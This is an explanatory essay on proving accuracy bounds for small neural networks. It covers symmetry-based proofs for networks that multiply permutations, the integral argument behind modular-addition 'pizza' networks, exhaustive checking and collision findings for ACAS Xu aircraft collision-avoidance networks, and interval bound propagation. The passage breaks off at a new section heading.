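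The right answer is z = xy, and x⁻¹(xy)y⁻¹ = *e*, so the right answer scores g(*e*) on every pair. A wrong answer never gives *e*, because x⁻¹zy⁻¹ = *e* rearranges to z = xy. As z runs through all 120 elements, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ takes each of the 120 values once. So every pair has the same 120 scores, attached to different answers, with g(*e*) always attached to the right one.

A bi-equivariant network is therefore right on all 14,400 pairs if g(*e*) is larger than the other 119 values of g, and wrong on every pair if g(*e*) is not the largest value. On the pair (*e*, *e*), the network's score for each z is g(z), so one forward pass gives all 120 values and can prove an accuracy of 100%.

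This proof is as tight as possible and 14,400 times shorter than brute force, but it contains almost nothing about how the network finds an answer. The same proof works for very different functions g. For example, g could count the objects that a permutation leaves in place, which is five for the identity and at most three for any other permutation. It could also be 1 at the identity and 0 everywhere else, or 120 random numbers with the largest at the identity. The proof does show that the network treats all pairs alike, which is a substantial fact, but it uses brute force on the one pair it examines.

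### Symmetry by design and symmetry by training

The derivation started from an assumption. How much computation the proof takes, and what we can learn from it, depend on how the verifier establishes that assumption.

A designer could build the symmetry into the architecture. The network might have 120 adjustable numbers, one for each value of g, and fixed wiring that works out x⁻¹zy⁻¹ and looks up the corresponding number. It would then be bi-equivariant whatever its weights were. This fact would belong in the soundness argument, which doesn't count towards the length of the proof, and the verifier's entire run would be one forward pass. There is a whole field of equivariant networks, whose designers build in symmetries that they know the task to have. Proofs about such networks get the symmetry free. (A reader may still learn a good deal about the mechanism from the designer's blueprint,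 but that knowledge doesn't come from the proof.)

The networks that Wu and colleagues studied have no such symmetry built into their architecture. Networks with random weights don't show it, and the trained ones only approximate it, so a verifier has to establish the approximate symmetry from the weights. Comparing the scores on all pairs would take as many forward passes as brute force. To save work, the verifier has to find something in the weights that forces the scores to be symmetric, which requires some knowledge of the mechanism. A proof from a learned symmetry is therefore likely to reveal more than one from a built-in symmetry, even though both end with the same single check.

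### Five numbers and twenty-five neurons

Each network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. A neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It multiplies the output by a separate weight for each answer z and adds each product to that answer's score.

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons form families, each built on a set of vectors that every group element shuffles. They call these families ρ-set circuits, where ρ is a way of representing group elements as matrices. In one of the simplest, the vectors are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Each permutation of the five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that shuffles the points in the same way. The family needs 25 neurons, one for every ordered pair of points.

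For this family, the formulas reduce to something that needs no geometry. Give the five objects five different numbers, a₁ to a₅. The neuron for the pair (i, j) compares two objects: the one that x sends to i, written x⁻¹(i), and the one to which y sends j, written y(j). Its output is

max(0, a(x⁻¹(i)) − a(y(j))),

where a(k) is the number of object k. It lowers the score of every answer that sends j to i by this amount (apart from a constant that is the same for all answers).

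Suppose the right answer, xy, sends j to i. Then y sends j to an object that x sends to i, so x⁻¹(i) and y(j) are the same object. The difference is zero and the neuron outputs nothing. This is true for every j, so no neuron lowers the score of the right answer. For a wrong answer, at least two of the five comparisons involve different objects. The five differences add up to zero, because each object appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so if they are not all zero, at least one is positive. Every wrong answer therefore loses some of its score.

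In the earlier example, x swaps 1 and 2, and y swaps 2 and 3. Here the objects are numbered 1 to 5 in order. The right answer loses nothing. The identity permutation, which sends each number to itself, is a wrong answer. Its five differences are 2 − 1, 1 − 3, 3 − 2, 4 − 4 and 5 − 5. Two of them are positive, each equal to 1, so this answer loses 2.

This explains the symmetry as well as how the network answers a single case. Substituting w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ turns an answer's total loss into the sum of max(0, a(w(k)) − a(k)) over the five objects k. This sum depends only on w.

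The account also explains something the proof does not address, which is why networks learn some representations much more often than others. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) reported this in *A Toy Model of Universality*, where networks trained on the same task learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. Wu and colleagues point out that a complete circuit for the more common one needs 25 neurons, while a circuit for the other needs 100.

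### From the ideal network to the real one

The verifier's hint assigns each neuron to a family and lists the vectors it uses. The verifier first checks that every group element shuffles the vectors in each family. It also checks that all neurons in a family use the same vector **a** (which in the simple family means the same five numbers) and that every pair of vectors has the same weight. It then uses the hint to build an idealized version of the network that is exactly bi-equivariant. The idealized model's margin *M*, the lead of the right answer over the closest wrong answer, is the same for all 14,400 pairs, so one forward pass is enough to compute it.

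The verifier must then extend the proof from the idealized network to the real one. For each pair, it computes an upper bound, *L*, on how much the lead could shrink when the real weights replace the idealized ones. For example, if the ideal lead is 10, and the real weights lower the right answer's score by at most 3 and raise any wrong answer's score by at most 4, the real lead is at least 3. The verifier counts the network as correct on every pair where *M* is larger than *L*. With a bad hint, the idealized model is far from the real network, so *L* is too large and the accuracy bound is lower.

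To bound the change in any one score, Wu and colleagues add three terms:

- the error in the output weights, times the size of the hidden layer's activity;
- the size of the idealized output weights, times the error in the hidden layer's activity;
- the error in the constants that the network adds to the scores.

The inequality holds for any two networks of this shape, whatever their task. The verifier evaluates it separately for all 14,400 pairs, so the symmetry has reduced only part of the proof to one case. The verifier saves time by not computing 120 scores for each pair. With *m* neurons and a group of size |G|, its running time grows as *m*|G|², while that of brute force grows as *m*|G|³. For S5, the verifier took 0.75 seconds and brute force took 2.20 seconds, so the proof was about three times faster to check. The speedup can be less than 120-fold because growth rates leave out constant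 factors.

### When the bound is 100% and when it is zero

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, each on 40% of the pairs. Brute force gives an average accuracy of 100%. The verifier proves an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Its bound is close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest, so almost no network has a bound near the average of 50.4%.

Many of the failures can be traced to one of two faults. In some networks, the vector **a** differs from neuron to neuron within a family. In others, a family lacks neurons for some of its pairs, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the complete sum in the way that other networks approximate an integral to do modular addition. Their method can't prove bi-equivariance for a network with either fault. The average bound is 91.7% for the 55% of networks that have neither. Since 55% of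 91.7% is 50.4%, the remaining networks contribute almost nothing to the overall average. The faults are more common in some other groups. They affect 48% of the networks trained on S4, the permutations of four objects, and 78% of those trained on A5, which contains half of the permutations in S5.

Wu and colleagues reasonably count these failures as a success for the method. All the networks fit the descriptions in earlier papers, and the team noticed that they didn't understand some of them only when they tried and failed to prove bounds. The networks with inconsistent vectors also had larger weights and were less confident in the right answers, which suggests that training had left them with a poorer solution. So the failed bounds pointed to a real difference between the networks, which measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

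We may still partly understand a network whose bound is 0%. In the five-number account, each neuron compares two objects using its own numbers. Even if these numbers differ from neuron to neuron, a neuron outputs zero when it compares an object with itself, so no neuron lowers the score of the right answer. This is still true if some neurons are missing. But there is no longer a guarantee that every wrong answer's score is lowered, or that it is lowered by the same amount on every equivalent pair. If the team's description of individual neurons still applies to these networks, half of the explanation of a single answer still holds, but it doesn't raise the bound because the symmetry is gone.

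The hint came from an automatic procedure that fits representations to the neurons and groups similar vectors. The grouping step was fragile, so for each network Wu and colleagues ran the procedure several times and kept the hint that gave the highest bound. The search doesn't add to the length of the proof, but it followed a procedure that people had designed after working out the mechanism.

### What earlier explanations could prove

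Two earlier explanations of the same networks gave no useful bound. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks turn x and y into matrices, multiply them, and give each answer a score that is highest when it matches the product. In the network they examined most closely, two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When they kept only those patterns, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70%. This is strong evidence by ordinary standards, but a proof must also show how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, which the account doesn't explain.

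The other explanation came from Dashiell Stander and colleagues in 2024. They observed that each neuron's output is near zero when xy belongs to a particular set of permutations, typically all those that send one given object to another. This matches the zeros in the five-number account, which are why the right answer keeps its score. But it leaves open what the neuron outputs for other values of xy. Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier based on this explanation that assumed the worst about everything left open, and it returned 0% for every network. The right answer led in the idealized models, but the bound on the error was much larger than the lead. Wu and colleagues allow that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, so the 0% result doesn't show that the explanation was false.

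Wu and colleagues also found that intervening on the network, a more common kind of test, was too lenient. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation with interventions such as reversing the sign of some of the network's weights and measuring the accuracy. Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks that add numbers modulo 53. The explanation cannot be true of these networks, because the group has only trivial subgroups, yet the results went in the same direction. For example, reversing the signs for one input brought accuracy down to 0% in both cases, while reversing them for both inputs did not reduce it. A tight bound is better evidence for an explanation than interventions that would give the same results if the explanation were false.

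### Where the operations go

Gross, a co-author of the paper, told Filan that an interpretation has to explain both how the answer can be computed and how this particular network comes to compute it that way. For the first part, he said, symmetry gives a compact argument that the idealized model of these networks is always right. As in the max-of-four proofs, nearly all of the computation goes into error terms, which here bound the gap between the idealized model and the real network, because the error bound takes time proportional to *m*|G|², while one forward pass takes time proportional to *m*|G|. For S5, the bound takes 120 times as long as the forward pass, ignoring constant factors.

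The length of the proof therefore depends little on its central idea. A simpler idealized model, or one much harder to follow, would hardly change the length as long as the error bound stayed the same. The error bound also has little to do with group multiplication. Gross had thought that the inequalities he devised for the max-of-four networks might be specific to that task, but he then found that they also worked for group multiplication and modular addition.

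The proof also leaves out the best part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues prove in an appendix that circuits of the simple kind always give the highest score to the right answer, using an argument equivalent to the one about differences that add up to zero. The verifier doesn't use this result, and instead runs the idealized model on one pair and reads off the margin. Someone who studied only the proof would learn the form of each neuron, because establishing the symmetry requires it, but would have to work out for themselves why that form favours the right answer.

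### Does a symmetry explain?

Filan suggested to Gross that these tasks were a special case, since group theory is the study of symmetry and language isn't obviously symmetric. Gross replied that the symmetry in these networks is made of simpler parts that he expects to find in language too. Some details of the input, such as which synonym is used, are irrelevant, and once you ignore them, the remaining cases look the same. In this broad sense, finding a symmetry means finding "the variations that don't matter", and Gross thinks explanations can't be compressed without it.

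He also guessed that if a large language model treats two capitalisations of a word the same, a proof could merge the data points that differ only in capitalisation and keep a useful bound. He expects that most existing interpretations more complicated than that "would completely destroy the bound". If he is right, the first facts that anyone proves about large models will mostly be that the network treats certain inputs alike, whatever it does with them, which is the kind of fact the single-check proof uses.

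In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, the philosopher Marc Lange (2016) gives an independent reason to think that a proof from a symmetry can explain why a result is true. One of his examples, from the mathematician Paul Zeitz, involves a biased coin. If you choose a number *p* at random between 0 and 1, make a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and toss it 2,000 times, the chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, as is the chance of any other number of heads from 0 to 2,000. You can prove this by repeated integration, in which everything cancels at the end as if by luck.

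The other proof uses a symmetry. It treats each toss as another random number between 0 and 1, which counts as heads if it is below *p*. The number of heads then gives *p*'s position when all 2,001 random numbers are sorted by size. They are all produced in the same way, so *p* is equally likely to be in any position, and every number of heads is equally likely. For Lange, this proof explains the result because what is striking about the result is that all the chances are equal, and the proof traces this to a similar equality in the set-up. Brute-force proofs fail to explain such results because they use the whole set-up without identifying which feature is responsible.

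Lange (2025), in *Explanatory Proofs and Grounding in Mathematics*, makes the same point with an example that closely resembles measuring accuracy. The digit 7 appears exactly 50,000 times in the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. Counting through the list proves this but, in his view, doesn't explain it at all. The better proof adds 0 to the list and pads every number to five digits with leading zeros. That makes 100,000 numbers with 500,000 digits, and each of the ten digits must appear equally often.

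By this standard, the single-check proof explains why the network does equally well on all 14,400 pairs, and the brute-force proof doesn't. But symmetry tells you less about the network than it does about Lange's examples. The chances of the 2,001 outcomes must add up to 1, so you can work them out once you know they are equal. If a network treats all pairs alike, you know only that its accuracy is either 100% or 0%. You need a forward pass to find out which, and that is itself a brute-force calculation, so the single-check proof doesn't explain why the answers are right.

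Lange's theory can accommodate this, because he thinks a symmetry explains a result only when the result's own symmetry is what stands out and needs explaining. What stands out can change. He describes a number trick for which one proof explains why it works for every pair of starting numbers. That proof makes a further pattern noticeable, which takes a different proof to explain. Similarly, a person who wonders why the network never fails may be satisfied with the symmetry, and may then want to know how the network gets even one answer right. Interpretability researchers usually start with the second question.

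Vivanco (2024), in *The Arbitrariness of Symmetry in Mathematical Proofs*, rejects the link between symmetry and explanation altogether. Lange had compared several proofs that two crossing lines in a symmetrical trapezoid have the same length, and dismissed the one that uses coordinates as brute force. Vivanco writes this proof out in full, finds the same symmetry in its pairs of matching triangles, and concludes that symmetry depends on how someone presents a proof and so cannot separate proofs that explain from proofs that don't. This is a reasonable worry about short proofs in geometry, where a writer can easily mention a symmetry or leave it out. It has less force for networks, because using the symmetry reduces the number of times a verifier must run the idealized model from 14,400 to one.

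### Pigeons and holes

Proof complexity, the branch of logic that studies how long proofs must be, offers an extreme example of how much a symmetry can shorten a proof. The pigeonhole principle states that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. Resolution is a simple proof system, widely used in automated reasoning, whose only rule derives "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". As Cook and Pitassi (1990) recount in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, Armin Haken first showed that resolution proofs of the principle must grow faster than any polynomial in *n*, and later work strengthened this to exponential growth.

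Resolution cannot use the fact that all the holes are alike. After a proof has covered the case where the last pigeon is in the first hole, it must cover the case where that pigeon is in the second hole from scratch. In the 1980s, Balakrishnan Krishnamurthy proposed an additional rule that lets you go in one step from a derived statement to any symmetrical version of it, provided that the symmetry leaves the original assumptions unchanged. With this rule, the pigeonhole principle has proofs of polynomial length.

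An informal proof of the pigeonhole principle also uses symmetry. Since the holes are interchangeable, we can assume that the last pigeon is in the last hole. Removing both leaves the same problem with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, and repeating this step eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole. Anyone can see why two pigeons don't fit separately into one hole. How much a proof from symmetry explains depends partly on how easy the remaining case is to understand, and in the network proof that case is a forward pass through 128 neurons, which is not easy to understand.

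Counting can also make the proof short. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) uses it to give polynomial-length proofs in Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic, which have no special rule for symmetry. Either symmetry or counting can therefore reduce the proof from exponential to polynomial length, so we can't tell from the length alone whether a proof relies on the holes being interchangeable or on there being too few of them.

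## Trying every input: modular addition and aircraft collision avoidance

If a network has few possible inputs, a computer can check the brute-force proof in well under a second, without needing a symmetry to reduce the number of cases. That proof reveals nothing about the mechanism, but a measure based on length penalises it only when there are many inputs, and the number of inputs may have little to do with how the network works.

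### Adding numbers around a circle

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero on reaching a fixed number *p*, as the hours do at twelve. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of inputs. Some of the networks used a method that Zhong and colleagues named the pizza algorithm:

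1. The network places both numbers on a circle, with a at the angle ka and b at the angle kb. Here k is 2π/59 times some whole number.
2. It averages the two points. The midpoint lies in the direction k(a + b)/2, or directly opposite, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the centre.
3. A middle layer of 512 neurons doubles the midpoint's angle, which gives k(a + b). (Opposite directions differ by half a turn, so doubling makes them the same.)
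4. Each possible answer c gets a score that depends on how close its own angle, kc, is to the doubled one.

The score is |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. The network computes this score on several circles at once, each with its own k, because one circle is unreliable when a and b lie almost opposite each other, so that their midpoint is close to the centre. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

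The third step is puzzling because a ReLU neuron can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Zhong and colleagues pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so a few such neurons could in principle double an angle. The network whose weights they examined used a more complicated combination of 44 neurons for its first circle. They merged these neurons into one function and found that its values around the circle closely followed a cosine of twice the angle. For another network, they compared the formula for the score with all 59³ = 205,379 of the network's scores. With one circle isolated, the formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

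Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* as treating the layer as a black box and listing its outputs. They object that listing is not feasible for larger inputs and "does not constitute an insight-rich explanation". They think a description checked only by running the layer on every input shows no understanding of how the layer works inside. That judgement is a little harsh, given the formula with |cos t| and |sin t|, but nobody had yet explained how the neurons in a trained network double the angle.

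### One rectangle per neuron

Yip and colleagues trained networks of the same kind and found that most neurons serve mainly one circle. Each neuron has an input phase φ, which sets the direction of the midpoint it responds to most strongly, and an output phase, which sets the answers whose scores it raises most. The output phase is almost exactly 2φ, and the neurons' input phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

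Leaving aside the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron on a circle, a neuron therefore adds

w × ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ)

to the score of answer c, where w is the neuron's weight. This is the area of a rectangle of width w, and its height is the value of a curve at the point φ. Adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under the curve with rectangles, as students do before they learn to integrate. The exact area is

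∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the third and fourth steps should produce.

The identity follows from substituting θ = φ + k(a + b)/2. With D = k(a + b − c), the integrand becomes ReLU[cos θ] × cos(2θ − D). The integral covers a full circle, so shifting the starting point doesn't change it. The second cosine expands to cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The sine part cancels because its values at θ and −θ are opposite. This leaves cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, and that integral is ⅔.

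The sum depends on twice the midpoint's angle because the neurons' effect on the answers goes around the circle twice as φ goes around once. The argument is closely related to the symmetry proofs for group multiplication. Gross told Filan that the change of variable moves everything that depends on the inputs out of the integral, so one only has to check that what is left is positive. He said this symmetry inspired the later work on groups.

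### How good is the approximation?

A real layer has a finite number of neurons, so the proof has to bound the difference between the rectangles and the curve. Yip and colleagues first split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear, which makes it easy to describe separately, and its integral is zero. They then bound the error for the |x|/2 part as follows:

- Sort the neurons by phase and lay their rectangles side by side around the circle, so that each covers an interval from v to v′.
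- Whatever a, b and c are, the curve never rises or falls by more than 2 per unit of angle. At a distance d from φ, it is therefore within 2d of the rectangle's height.
- Add up these worst cases over the interval. If φ lies inside it, the total is (v′ − φ)² + (φ − v)². If φ lies outside, it is the difference between the two squares instead of their sum. (The formula printed in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round.)
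- Add a further term for neurons whose output phase is not exactly double the input phase.

None of these quantities depends on a, b or c, so a single pass over the neurons covers all 3,481 pairs and all 59 answers. Yip and colleagues say the amount of computation is proportional to the number of neurons plus *p*. The table shows their results for the network they studied most closely, which uses four circles. Errors are percentages of the average size of the integral, so a bound of 100% would be no better than guessing that the integral is always zero.

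| Circle (whole number in k) | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from brute force | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound on the error | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The bounds are informative, but they are about 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors. One reason is that they ignore cancellation. Suppose the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 across a rectangle of height 1. The rectangle is too high on the left and too low on the right, and the two errors cancel exactly, but the bound adds them together. Errors also cancel between neighbouring rectangles when the neurons are too crowded in one stretch of the circle and too sparse in the next. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate these effects with little computation. Gross told Filan that they know which points the network uses but not why those points approximate the integral as well as they do.

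The interpretation explains why the method works in principle, but not why these particular 512 neurons carry it out so accurately. That gap shows in the loose bound, whereas the brute-force figure of 3% to 5% could easily lead a reader to think nothing remained to explain. This is good evidence for grading explanations by what they can prove with little computation.

The same pattern appears in most of the other networks that Yip and colleagues trained. In 100 of 151, every neuron's main input circle matches its main output circle. These networks have 358 circles in total, and the actual errors are small for 82% of them. The median bound for those circles is 47% of the bound from guessing zero.

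More work is needed to turn this result into a performance bound. It covers only one layer and leaves out smaller contributions, such as the path that bypasses the layer. It also takes the neurons' phases and widths as given. A verifier would have to confirm that the real weights fit this description, and Yip and colleagues leave for future work the problem of doing so in fewer steps than the number of neurons times *p*. The brute-force proof already establishes 100% accuracy for the complete network.

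A complete list of outputs can also suggest the wrong mechanism. The networks in an earlier study by Neel Nanda and colleagues used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, which multiplies its inputs, whereas the pizza algorithm averages them. The clock algorithm's scores follow cos(k(a + b − c)), without the pizza formula's factor that depends on a − b. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the scores of their pizza network. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the pizza formula 86%. For the |x|/2 part's contribution alone, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

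The difference comes from a weaker signal that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. This signal raises the correct score most when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weakest. Someone with all 205,379 scores but no access to the weights would reasonably have chosen the clock algorithm.

### From 59 to a million

At *p* = 59, someone who only wanted to know whether the network is right would try every input rather than use the integral. The middle layer multiplies by two matrices of 512 by 128 numbers, which takes 131,072 multiplications for each pair of inputs. The table compares the approximate number of steps at *p* = 59 with the number at *p* = 1,000,000, for a layer of the same size.

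| | Growth | *p* = 59 | *p* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the layer on every pair | 131,072*p*² | 456 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Comparing the weights with the ideal | 512*p* | 30,208 | 512 million |
| Bounding the error of the integral | 512 + *p* | 571 | 1 million |

A computer that does ten billion multiplications a second would finish the brute-force check in a twentieth of a second for a modulus of 59, and in about five months for a modulus of a million. Even counting the steps needed to compare the weights, the integral argument takes about as many steps for a million as brute force does for 59.

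Brute force takes 256*p* times as many steps as comparing the weights. That ratio is 1,280 at *p* = 5, about 15,000 at *p* = 59, and 256 million at *p* = 1,000,000, but the integral argument is the same in each case and equally illuminating. The number of operations a proof saves on one particular network is therefore a poor measure of the insight it gives, because that number depends mostly on the size of the task.

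How a proof's length grows with *p* is more informative than the length itself. The length of a brute-force proof grows with the square of *p*, so a proof whose length grows only in proportion to *p* must rely on something that many pairs have in common, however large *p* becomes. This is a good reason to report growth rates alongside operation counts, as Gross and colleagues do.

A single trained network doesn't have a growth rate. To state one, you have to imagine a family of networks and decide what gets larger from one to the next. The table keeps the layer at 512 neurons, but a network that added modulo a million would probably need more, since neighbouring answers would be much closer together on each circle. The rate also depends on what you vary. With two inputs, the number of cases brute force has to check grows only as the square of the modulus, while for the networks that find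 the largest of several numbers, it grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. If the network grows while the set of inputs stays the same, brute force can do better than methods that use the network's internal structure.

### Rounding the inputs of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers worked out the best action for many situations and stored the results in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for practical flight computers. Kyle Julian and colleagues trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes. The five inputs to each network are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible actions: do nothing, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

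These networks became a standard test for neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove properties such as "if an intruder is close and approaching from the left, turn strongly right". The inputs can take any value within a range, so verifiers can't try them all. They instead track whole regions of inputs through the layers, which can be very slow. One verifier from 2020 still needed 1.7 hours for a single property.

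In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) made the list of inputs to check finite by adding a layer at the front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest value in the original table. With 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, the rest of the network can receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs. A verifier can run it on all of them and check any number of properties against the results.

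Julian and colleagues could not share their training data, so Jia and Rinard trained two networks themselves. They compared their method with ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the layers, on a property that usually takes verifiers the longest to check. Only 60 of the rounded inputs fall within the property's scope. The times are in seconds.

| | Smaller network (5 layers of 50 neurons) | Larger network (7 layers of 100) |
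|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 | 171.239 |
| Trying the 60 relevant inputs | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Trying all 860,672 inputs | 0.384 | 0.866 |

For the larger network, trying the relevant inputs was about 86,000 times faster than ReluVal, even though ReluVal uses the network's structure. ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one, while trying all the inputs took only 2.3 times as long. But the two methods prove different things. ReluVal covers every value in a continuous range for the network as trained, while the 60 runs cover every value only because the rounding layer replaces each one with a point on the list.

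Jia and Rinard therefore obtained a short proof by adding a layer to the network that rounds each input to the nearest point in the table. The layer doesn't alter inputs that are already points in the table, so on those the smaller network still recommends the same action as the table 96.87% of the time, and the larger one 98.54%. Between points, the aircraft now gets the network's answer for the nearest point instead of its answer for the exact situation. Jia and Rinard did not measure the effect of this in flight. They rely on earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest point in the original table gave effective advice. The extra layer adds about 2% to the running time.

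Trying every input gives an exact proof of performance. The verifier can run the same software that will run on the aircraft, so the proof accounts for the computer's rounding errors, which Gross and colleagues did not cover in their own proofs. But a reader learns little from the proof, because the method works just as well on any program with a few inputs, whether or not it is a neural network.

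The network was only ever a substitute for a table, but it is so much smaller than the table that there is probably something to learn from how it works. The part of the table that one network replaces holds 860,672 × 5, or about 4.3 million, scores. The smaller network has roughly 10,800 weights, yet it picks the same action as the table 97% of the time. It must exploit regularities in the table to do so, and the proof by enumeration doesn't show what they are.

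### Every answer checked, and still a collision

The properties in the standard test concern one answer at a time, so they don't establish that an aircraft following the advice second after second will avoid a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) extended the rounding idea to the complete loop of network and aircraft.

They worked backwards from collisions. They divided all situations where the two aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, rounded those positions, and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the command that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier situation was left or until they reached one where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, more than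 60,760 feet apart. In the second case, they had found a complete path to a collision.

The search found such paths within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed them on the original system, without any rounding, and the aircraft still collided, even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every command and an intruder flying straight at a constant speed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn that took it back into that path.

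They could prove safety only under narrower conditions. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This guarantee applies only to the rounded system. Just below that range, at 964.1 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system.

The failures were more informative than the proof. In one, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −π to π. These angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. The 3.7 million good cases, by contrast, showed only that there was no bad path among them. Bak and Tran suggest that their method could be attractive for certification,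 and remark that a system with a rounding layer "behaves like a large lookup table".

### Five inputs or five hundred

The original networks, without rounding, are still among the benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which gives verifiers 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. When the benchmark was new, verifiers took days on some of these combinations or never finished.

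In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran collision-avoidance networks on every point of two simplified tables, one for turns and one for climbs and descents, and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. The combined system is right at every point in the tables. They need this result for certification, and an unilluminating proof serves that purpose as well as any other.

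The guarantee covers only the points checked, not the values between them. An earlier version of the idea covered those values too, by dividing a reduced set of situations into 304,000 boxes and using verifiers to check each box as a whole. Christensen and colleagues note that tables for the full specification would be up to 10,000 times larger than theirs. Checking them all may still be manageable, since a check 10,000 times as long as Jia and Rinard's would take less than two and a half hours.

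Rounding does not make every network easy to check, though. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) studied networks whose inputs, weights and internal calculations all use limited-precision numbers. They proved that deciding whether such a network can violate a simple property is NP-complete, as it is with exact numbers. The worst-case running time of every known method for NP-complete problems grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

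Limited precision makes the number of possible inputs finite, but that number still grows exponentially with how many numbers each input contains. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels even if each pixel is only black or white. Jia and Rinard's method is fast because each input to their networks contains only five numbers. Adding five more, each rounded to one of 41 values, would raise the number of combinations to about 10¹⁴ and the checking time from 0.866 seconds to more than three years.

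## Bounds computed from the architecture alone

When there are too many inputs to try, a verifier can compute bounds on the network's output that hold across a whole region of inputs. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which follows the same steps for every network with the same architecture and requires no understanding of what the network learned. Filan described earlier proofs about networks as basically interval propagation, and Gross added only "case analysis."

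Such proofs are usually meant to show local robustness. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) calls a network locally robust on an input if no change within a chosen limit alters its answer. For a photograph, the limit might be 2/255, which lets each colour value of each pixel change by up to two steps in either direction on its scale from 0 to 255. A person would hardly notice such a change, but it can make an ordinary network mistake one object for another.

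### Pushing a box through the layers

The region is a box, which gives each input number a centre and a radius. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, set out the rules for moving a box through a network:

- A layer with weights W and constants b turns the centre c into Wc + b and the radius r into |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs.
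- ReLU acts separately on the two ends of each range, c − r and c + r.

The final box contains every output the network can produce from the region. If the right answer's lowest score in the box is above every other answer's highest score, the network is right on the whole region. The soundness argument takes a few lines and holds for any weights. The computation takes about as much compute as two forward passes, since each layer needs one multiplication for the centre and one for the radius.

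For example, a network could have two inputs, with x₁ between 2.5 and 3.5 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5. Their centres are 3 and 1, and both radii are 0.5. The network's two neurons are A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂). The sum in A has a centre of 4 and a radius of 1, so it lies between 3 and 5. The sum in B has a centre of 5 and a radius of 1.5, so it lies between 3.5 and 6.5. Both sums are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.

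| Output | Box | True range |
|---|---|---|
| A + B | 6.5 to 11.5 | 6.5 to 11.5 |
| B − A | −1.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The box for the sum is exact, but the box for the difference is five times too wide. B − A is x₂, which is never negative here. If the network outputs "yes" whenever B − A is above zero, it outputs "yes" on the whole region. The verifier can't prove this because it keeps only the two ranges, not the fact that A and B rise and fall together, so it pairs the lowest B with the highest A. (The max row-diff trick ignores cancellation in the same way.) In a deep network, each layer starts from boxes that are already too wide.

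### Keeping formulas, and splitting into cases

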